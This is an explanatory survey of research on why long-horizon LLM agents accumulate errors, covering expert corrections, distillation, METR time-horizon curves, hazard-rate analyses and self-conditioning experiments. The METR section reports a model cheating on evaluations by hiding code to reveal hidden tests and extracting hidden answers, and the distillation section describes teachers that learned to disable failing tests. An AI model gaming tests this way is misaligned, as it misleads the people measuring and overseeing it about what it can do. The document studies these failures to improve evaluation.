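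The shape of the curve is hard to interpret too. The formula squares the gap between the means, so a gap that grows linearly produces a curve that bends upwards. The late turns also come only from unfinished runs, and the student may be stuck in many of these. The measurement is good evidence of covariate shift, but it can't show whether the resulting loss grows linearly or quadratically.

### Handing a run over to an expert

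Lauffer and colleagues tried to reduce the shift with *on-policy expert corrections*, an adaptation of DAgger:

1. The student starts the task and acts until a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over from the same history, which the software rewrites in the expert's tool format. Nobody tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The expert finishes the task, and the developers keep the run only if the patch passes all the unit tests.
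4. The student trains on the expert's turns, with its own earlier turns as context.

In one of their runs, a program for checking configuration files failed to recognise a list of files to ignore. The student spent 29 turns paging through the same few files. The expert then found that the code accepted only a string, wrote a script to reproduce the error and fixed it. An expert working alone would probably never have produced a history with 29 wasted turns, so ordinary demonstrations don't show how to continue from one.

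The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A patch succeeds if it passes the benchmark's tests.

| Further training of the 32B student | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of runs, so comparing them is fair. The 4-point difference is 20 tasks, or about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. Evaluation details can change a score by about as much. An existing 32-billion-parameter model trained only on expert runs scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%.

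If covariate shift gets worse over a run, corrections from later turns should help more. Lauffer and colleagues tested this with three training sets of equal size that differed in when the expert took over. The student solved 31.0% of tasks after training on handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The results rise in the expected order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight tasks.

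Which turns the student copied mattered more. When the 32B student also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs, its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, erasing nearly the whole gain. The 7B student's result didn't change. Removing repetitive runs also helped. The filter dropped any run with the same action three times in a row, or with 20 or more consecutive file-reading commands. It removed only 3.6% of the 32B student's runs, but without it that student's success rate was 36.4%, and the 7B student's success rate on a smaller benchmark fell from 17% to 11%.

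All of these repetitive runs had passed the unit tests. Even if their patches were all correct, copying whole successful runs taught the student to loop, in this case because every turn got credit for the final result.

The method lacks DAgger's guarantee, which depends on labels from the states the current student reaches. In a corrected run, only the expert's first turn starts from a history the student wrote alone, and every later turn follows the expert's own repairs. The student's part of the history also goes out of date as training changes the student. Repeated rounds of collection would help keep it current, but Lauffer and colleagues trained on a fixed set.

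The test filter leaves another gap in the training data because it removes states from which even the expert failed to recover. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which trains agents to write tests for hardware designs, cites earlier work showing that discarding failed runs gives easy cases too much weight.

The collected runs suggest that many of the student's mistakes are repairable. Claude solved 62.3% of the tasks when it took over from the 32B student, while the student alone succeeded in 36% of its attempts on problems from the same collection. Lauffer and colleagues report only the overall rate for these handovers. Success rates for each handover turn would have come close to measuring recoverability, which is how much a mistake worsens the outcome when an expert acts from then on.

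### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. On each turn, they choose at random, with weighted odds, whether the student or a stronger teacher acts, but the teacher labels every turn. The teacher acted on every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in each of the last three.

The student models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, and were tested on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the table, supervised fine-tuning means behaviour cloning on the teacher's successful runs.

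| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed on each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

At the two sizes, the mixed method beat fine-tuning by 4.4 and 6.4 points, and on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6. Each difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the results are treated as independent, so only the 6.4-point gap is clear on its own. The methods ranked in the same order at both sizes, which makes the result more convincing.

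The amount of training data also differed. Fine-tuning used 684 successful runs, whereas the mixed method collected 512 runs in each of five rounds and kept all those that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the patch worked. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training samples, the 4B student still did better with mixing. With the most data, it solved 26% of a 100-task subset, compared with 19% for fine-tuning.

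It is less clear that the gain comes from training on the student's own states. A deployed student takes every turn, but even in the last training rounds the student took only 40% of them, so the chance that it took any given ten turns in a row was about one in 10,000. The variant in which the student starts and the teacher finishes should come closer to deployment, because the student acts for up to 40 turns in a row, but it did worse. Frequent help from the teacher may matter because it keeps a weak student's runs on track long enough to produce useful examples.

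Li and colleagues also compared the students with the teacher in states that the students reached, measuring the average KL divergence per token over 100 runs by the 4B student. Under fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. Under both mixing methods, it stayed near 0.10 after the first drop. The rebound fits the idea that copying expert runs stops helping in states the expert never visits. But each value is an average over whole runs, plotted against the amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether disagreement grows from turn to turn.

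### Letting the teacher grade the student's words

On-policy distillation, one of the baselines in the table, lets the student act on every turn. The teacher never acts. It reads the student's run and computes the probability it would have given to each possible next token. With $s_k$ for the text before the $k$-th token the student wrote, $N$ for the number of those tokens and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, training minimizes

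$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_k)\big)\right].$$

A version that takes less compute scores only the token $y_k$ that the student wrote, using $\ln\pi_T(y_k\mid s_k)-\ln\pi(y_k\mid s_k)$. If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is $-2.3$, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is $+0.7$.

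This score works much like a learned reward for each token, computed in the states that the student reaches. It leaves out later consequences because each token's score depends only on the text before it. The justification is the same as for DAgger. If the teacher would choose well from any state, the student can match its next choice. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which Li and colleagues point out are unavailable for closed models such as GPT and Gemini. Their mixed method needs only the teacher's text.

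*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a 9-billion-parameter student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, the student's success rate rose from 57.9% to 60.5% with a version of the full divergence and to 61.7% with the single-token score. Behaviour cloning on the teacher's runs lowered it to 54.8%. The researchers deliberately kept failed runs in both cases, and they acknowledge that cloning only successful runs would be a stronger baseline.

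Low training loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour, however. When they trained a larger student, GLM-4.5-Air, on the divergence over only its most probable tokens, the loss fell but the student's output collapsed into repetition. Their analysis suggests a possible cause is that limiting the divergence to these tokens can push probability towards tokens the teacher never scored, even where student and teacher already agree. The single-token version remained stable.

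### Whose histories matter

Most of these comparisons change both the histories and the form of the feedback. Hou, Li and colleagues come closest to changing only the histories in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026). Their runs on SWE-bench Verified averaged about 85 turns. They trained each student three times with different random seeds, which shows how much results differ by chance between training runs.

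In one condition, the student completed a run and then trained on one randomly chosen turn. In another, the student wrote one reply at a random point in a stored teacher run, and the environment never executed the reply. Both conditions used the same kind of teacher score on one student reply at a time. The student started at 53.2% and reached an average of 57.7% with its own histories, but only 53.7% with the teacher's. The gap was 3.2 points for an older pair of models and 1.2 points on a web research benchmark, where results varied by about as much between training runs.

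This 4-point gap is the best evidence in this group that training on the student's own states helps over long runs. The student's histories were also fresher, since it produced new ones throughout training, but freshness doesn't seem to be essential. He et al. collected runs from the initial student once, scored them once and reused them. On their internal training data, the reused runs gave 60.2% and 63.7% for the two loss functions, compared with 61.6% and 61.3% for fresh runs, and took less than half the compute. On a harder benchmark, the reused runs did slightly worse.

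One likely reason is that training changed these students only a little, so most of the old states were still relevant. A student that improved by 40 points would probably need new runs.

Adding a small share of student histories to the teacher's can help. When Hou and colleagues let the student begin 10% of the stored runs before the teacher took over, success rose from 53.7% to 55.1%. It reached 57.1% when they also discarded the replies on which the teacher's predictions were least certain. Their full method, which also uses later events in each run to choose the most useful turns, reached 59.5%. Training on every turn of the student's own runs gave 56.3%, less than training on one random turn, so more feedback per run didn't help by itself.

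### Can the teacher judge unfamiliar states?

Correction on the student's states assumes that the teacher knows what to do there. Hou and colleagues found that in the first three turns after the teacher took over from the student, the teacher had low confidence on 35% of the student's replies, compared with 26% over all turns after the handover. This suggests that labels are less reliable where the student needs them most, although the teacher may also have low confidence because several good actions are available.

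Two studies of ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, disagree about what happens later in a run. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the student diverged further from the teacher with each turn. The paper argues that the student's errors accumulate until it leaves the states in which the teacher's feedback is reliable. After plain distillation from a general 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student had a success rate of 0.3%.

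The remedy was to start with one-turn runs and gradually allow longer ones, which raised the rate to about 24%. The same change raised success from 66% to 81% for a 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher trained on the task. This is expected if late turns do harm until the student has mastered the early ones.

In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern, with the largest divergence in the first few turns and less later on. Plain distillation also worked well in their experiments. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 83% using an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the task, and Wang and colleagues' curriculum lowered that to 80%. The earlier collapse therefore can't be due to the length of the runs alone, and the choice of teacher is one plausible reason for the difference.

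Zhou and colleagues also show why a small divergence can be misleading. In ALFWorld, failed runs often had a lower divergence than successful ones, especially at later turns. They attribute this to loops, because once a student has repeated the same useless command several times, both models predict that it will do so again. Suppose the context forces a share $\lambda$ of each model's probability onto the same continuations. The measured divergence is then at most $1-\lambda$ times the divergence between the remaining parts of their predictions, so at most a tenth of it when $\lambda=0.9$.

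The rising distance that Lauffer and colleagues measured is compatible with the falling divergence that Zhou and colleagues measured. The distance compares histories that two models wrote separately, while the divergence compares the models' next tokens after the same history. A student can be far from anything the expert would have done and still agree with the expert about the next token when the history makes that token obvious. Neither measurement can replace an estimate of how much value the student has lost.

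### Pass rates and the growth of loss

Lauffer and colleagues and Li and colleagues report success rates over tasks of all lengths, without varying the horizon. They show that correction from a stronger teacher can raise the success of fairly small models, but not that it changes the growth of error with horizon from quadratic to linear. Sorting the tasks by number of turns wouldn't be enough to test this, because hard problems take longer and an agent that gets stuck uses more turns.

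A pass-or-fail benchmark is also poorly suited to detecting quadratic growth. The largest possible total reward is 1, so the bound for behaviour cloning is $H\varepsilon$ instead of $H^2\varepsilon$. DAgger's bound, $\mu H\tilde\varepsilon$, is also linear in $H$ if the error rate and the reward lost per mistake, $\mu$, stay fixed.

For example, with 85 turns and an error rate of 0.1% in both cases, the first bound is 8.5 percentage points. If an expert could always limit the damage from one mistake to a tenth of the task's value, the second would be 0.85 points. Correction would then make a large difference without changing the growth from quadratic to linear. To detect such a change, an experiment would need a reward for each turn, a fixed error rate per turn, and tasks that get longer without getting harder in other ways.

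All these methods correct actions without testing whether a reward is right. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, unit tests are used to select runs to copy, while in distillation the teacher's probabilities replace a reward. The equivalent for a learned reward would be to retrain the reward model on labels for states the new policy reaches.

The difference matters because the teacher may have learned from a faulty reward. According to He and colleagues, companies often use distillation to combine the skills of several specialised teachers, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in a student of the same size. If one of those teachers has learned to disable failing tests, the student will learn to disable them too, and more correction on the student's own states will only make it do so more reliably.

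## What do success rates on longer tasks show?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not by how many turns an agent takes. A task therefore doesn't count as longer when an agent gets stuck on it.

The resulting measure, the time horizon, refers to how long tasks take people, not to the number of turns $H$ or how long an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

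### Fitting success against human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics processors. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and a task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its results:

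$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

The model succeeds half the time when $t=h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, $(t/h)^\beta$ must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is $h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. When $\beta=1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

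METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, and METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Early mistakes can therefore affect later work, which is necessary for errors to compound.

### The latest values

In the original data, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon.

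| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has actual human times for just five of those and estimates for the other 26.

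METR published a newer round of tests in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new round adds much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

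The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. In a March research note, METR (2026) altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

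### What cheating does to the curve

The hardest case so far is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

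METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

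When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, and with so few long tasks, a handful of such runs can move the whole curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in the rest. A logistic curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of 8.5 hours if cheating counts as failure, 16 hours if those runs are left out and 50 hours if cheating counts as success.

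Cheating also affects results that METR does publish. Metavert reports that in METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Without a matching figure for shorter tasks, it is unclear whether cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer. But automatic scores on long tasks do contain many false positives, which training on those scores would reward.

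### A half-life for agents

What could the shape of the curve reveal about how agents fail? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, starts from the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute of human work if nothing has gone wrong so far. If the hazard is a constant $\lambda$, the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With $h=\ln 2/\lambda$, this is

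$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h},$$

so an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the earlier $p^H$ calculation with minutes of human work in place of steps, so the risks add up without compounding.

The formula fixes the ratio between the horizons at any two success rates. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

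The later data fit a constant hazard less well. A constant hazard makes the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon for every model, but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter, and the six newer models in the table range from 4.3 to 10.3. The real success curves are shallower than a constant hazard would give, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

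Ord had already found a larger deviation in people, who succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. If their success rate had halved with every additional 1.5 hours, it would have been about 0.4% at 12 hours. One possible explanation is that people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much like a chess player's rating, and explains the data about as well as viewing the task as a chain of steps. If length measures difficulty in this way, a model fails a long task because the task is harder, not because it offers more chances to make a mistake.

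### Does the risk fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard to change by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the timescale and $k$ sets the shape. As the task goes on, the hazard stays constant if $k=1$, falls if $k<1$, and rises if $k>1$. For tasks short enough that failure is rare, the chance of failure is about $(t/s)^k$, so it grows in proportion to task length when $k=1$ and to the square of task length when $k=2$.

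Every AI model had a fitted $k$ below 1. The leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had about 0.37. Hamilton took this to mean that the hazard falls during a task, so an agent that has survived the early part becomes less likely to fail. In February 2026, Ord accepted this conclusion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard.

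The next table compares the three curves when all have the same 50% horizon, using $k=0.6$ for the Weibull curve and $\beta=0.8$ for the logistic one.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 1/10 of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 25% |
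| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are hard to tell apart at middling success rates. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted better for seven models. But they differ greatly at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

Differences between AI models in the shape of the curve are also doubtful. METR's March note compared many versions of the curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that much of the variation in measured slopes is noise. Ord likewise found that $k$ had changed little over the years, while the overall level of risk had dropped a lot.

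### The same curve from different tasks

There is a more basic objection to reading the curve as a falling hazard. METR observes each task at only one length, so the curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one of them from start to finish. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

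Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 92% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. The overall rate is 45% at two hours and 36% at four. If the overall hazard were constant, 58% at one hour would mean 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The overall hazard seems to fall because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones.

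Zhao gives each task its own difficulty $Z$ and writes the chance of success as $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $k$ now describes how the hazard changes within a task. If difficulty varies in the same way at every length, a logistic curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with any $k$ of at least $\beta$. A slope of 0.8 could come from a hazard that falls slightly ($k=0.8$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises steeply ($k=2$), depending on how much the tasks vary. Similarly, a Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that the $k$ within tasks is at least 0.6. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, fitting a single Weibull curve gave 0.53.

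Measuring more tasks, however accurately, wouldn't remove this ambiguity. Hamilton's and Ord's estimates may describe the combined curve well, but they can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information, because both runs face the same difficulty $Z$. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed is

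$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k}.$$

Two successes on a task of length $t$ are therefore as likely as one success on an equally difficult task of length $2^{1/k}t$. This holds for every $Z$, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. Two one-hour runs are as risky as one two-hour run if the hazard is constant ($k=1$), but only as risky as one run of about 1.4 hours if $k=2$.

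For the curve with a slope of 0.8, a single run at the 50% horizon succeeds half the time for any $k$. But two runs of the same task both succeed 33% of the time if $k=0.8$, 36% if $k=1$ and 43% if $k=2$. When two runs agree more often, the outcome depends more on the task and less on chance. Differences between tasks then account for more of the curve's shallowness, so success must fall more steeply within each task.

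METR's page gives an example of such agreement. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, two runs of a task would both succeed about 42% of the time across all these tasks. With a slope of 0.8, that corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6. This is only a rough guide, because a few runs can all have the same result even when the outcome isn't certain.

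Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs and estimated $1/k$, which is below 1 if the hazard rises. The main results cover models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The 95% interval lay entirely below 1 for all five of these models in the original task suite and for nine out of ten in the enlarged suite. GPT-5's estimates in the two suites were 0.27 and 0.46, or a $k$ of 3.7 and 2.2. No model's interval in the formal analysis lay entirely above 1, so the repeated runs give no evidence of a falling hazard.

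Taken at face value, a $k$ near 2 means that the risk of failing a task grows roughly with the square of its length while failure is still rare. Mistakes could produce this growth even if one didn't make the next more likely. For example, the risk would grow the same way at first if mistakes came at a steady rate and an agent could survive one but not two.

### What the reanalysis assumes

The result depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, including that repeated runs are independent once task difficulty is fixed. If a server fault spoiled several runs at once, their outcomes would match for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and the estimate of $k$ would be too high. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five intervals for the original suite stayed below 1, but only three of the five available for the enlarged suite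 did. This check can't remove the effect of faults that all batches share.

Another assumption is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Long tasks may come from different sources than short ones, and their lengths are often guesses. When Zhao used only the tasks in the enlarged suite that people had timed, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 1. Random errors in the human times would probably hide a rising hazard rather than create one, so they don't explain this. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore suggestive at best.

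Even if the statistics are right, $k$ describes a hazard within a task only if the agent's risk on a two-hour task equals its risk in the first two hours of a comparable ten-hour task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. A ten-hour task may need an idea that no two-hour task needs, so difficulty could grow faster than task length even if the agent's earlier work caused no problems.

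Some evidence suggests that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Zhao concludes that separating the explanations requires experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

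### From failure to reward error

METR's curves count all failures, whatever their cause. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and found that it gave up too early in 16, reasoned badly in 7 and chose a poor plan or tool in 6. It repeated a failed action in only 2, compared with 12 of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model, which suggests that recovery from mistakes had improved. A faulty reward could have taught o1 to give up early, but that behavior could also have many other causes. To isolate the effect of reward error, one would have to train otherwise identical agents on rewards with different errors and test them on tasks of increasing length.

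Separately from the shape of the curve, the time horizon has grown by about 15 doublings, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 17.4 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview. This growth counts strongly against any fixed limit on the length of tasks that language-model agents can do. Some people derive such limits by assuming a constant error rate per step, but the error rate has kept falling.

But errors could still compound while the horizon grows. To handle tasks four times as long, an agent needs to cut its error rate to a quarter if failure grows in proportion to length, or to a sixteenth if failure grows with the square of length. Either way, the horizon can keep growing as long as errors keep getting rarer, so we can't tell from a rising trend which relationship holds.

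The trend also comes mainly from tasks that a program can score, while learned rewards matter most where no program can check the result. METR's November tests included some work of that kind. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests don't show whether faulty rewards caused the poor results, but they suggest that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that depends on judgement.

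## Does each step become less reliable as a task goes on?

METR's success curves compare different tasks, so they can't show whether an agent's later steps are less reliable than its earlier ones. Testing this requires a task whose steps are all equally hard and can easily be checked one by one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a task from simple addition.

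### A running sum

At the start, the model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. If "doubt" is worth −64 and "alone" is worth 46, the correct totals after "doubt" and then "alone" are −64 and −18. Because the model is given the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any failure is in carrying out the steps.

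Sinha and colleagues measured two kinds of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, starting from the model's previous total, so an old mistake in that total doesn't by itself lower turn accuracy. For example, if the model reports −20 instead of −18 and the next word is worth 10, then −10 counts as a correct turn.

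The main test used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of numbers, stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs. Their accuracy declined when they had to keep a running total across turns, and declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

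### Planting mistakes in the history

As a run goes on, the history gets longer and accumulates the model's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two effects by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, any remaining drop in accuracy had to come from the length of the history. They then made a chosen share of the answers wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100 again.

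Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning, because a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make another.

Using larger models reduced the effect of length but not the effect of planted errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the planted errors increased. One likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum plausibly continues a list of wrong sums.

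Self-conditioning is covariate shift inside the context window. The model's mistakes become part of its context, which makes further mistakes more likely. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) attributes the build-up of agents' errors to the same shift that Ross and colleagues described. The cause may differ a little from the classical one. A cloned policy fails in a new state because it has no examples of what to do there, whereas a language model may have seen plenty of error-filled text and learned to continue it with more errors.

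### Rising error rates and compounding

The number of mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to the horizon even with self-conditioning. Suppose the error rate on each turn is 1% plus half the share of earlier turns that were wrong. The rate then levels off near 2%, and the expected number of mistakes is about 1.9 in 100 turns and 19.6 in 1,000.

If each earlier mistake instead adds one percentage point to the error rate, the expected number of mistakes is 1.7 in 100 turns and 6.3 in 200, so doubling the length multiplies it by 3.7. We can't distinguish these two rules from accuracy at turn 100, because a history in which a quarter of the answers are wrong also contains about 25 wrong answers. To do so, we would have to compare histories of different lengths with the same share of errors.

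When the total has to be right, though, errors compound even at a constant error rate, because an uncorrected mistake carries over into later totals.

### Reasoning, shorter histories and self-checking

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, perhaps because reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

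Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, while models without reasoning couldn't manage more than six.

Showing a model only its most recent turns helped too. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a software agent often needs to know what it did 40 turns ago. Asking models to recheck their totals helped Gemma3 early on, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

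The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on whether the model can ignore its old answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. On ten hard competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% with no draft to 41% with one wrong draft and 30% with two. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. Telling the models that a draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most of the benchmarks. The drafts often came from other models, so the experiment doesn't strictly test the effect of a model's own mistakes, but it shows that reasoning doesn't always protect against errors in the context.

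### MD5 by hand

MD5 is an algorithm that turns a message into a 128-bit code by scrambling four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b run the algorithm through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next, and one wrong digit anywhere would make the result wrong.

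The model got the digest right in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. If a correct digest requires every call to be right, the average reliability per call is about 99.75%. These figures exclude 71 other runs on the same provider that never produced a digest, either because the model looped or stopped early or because the run was an abandoned development test. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

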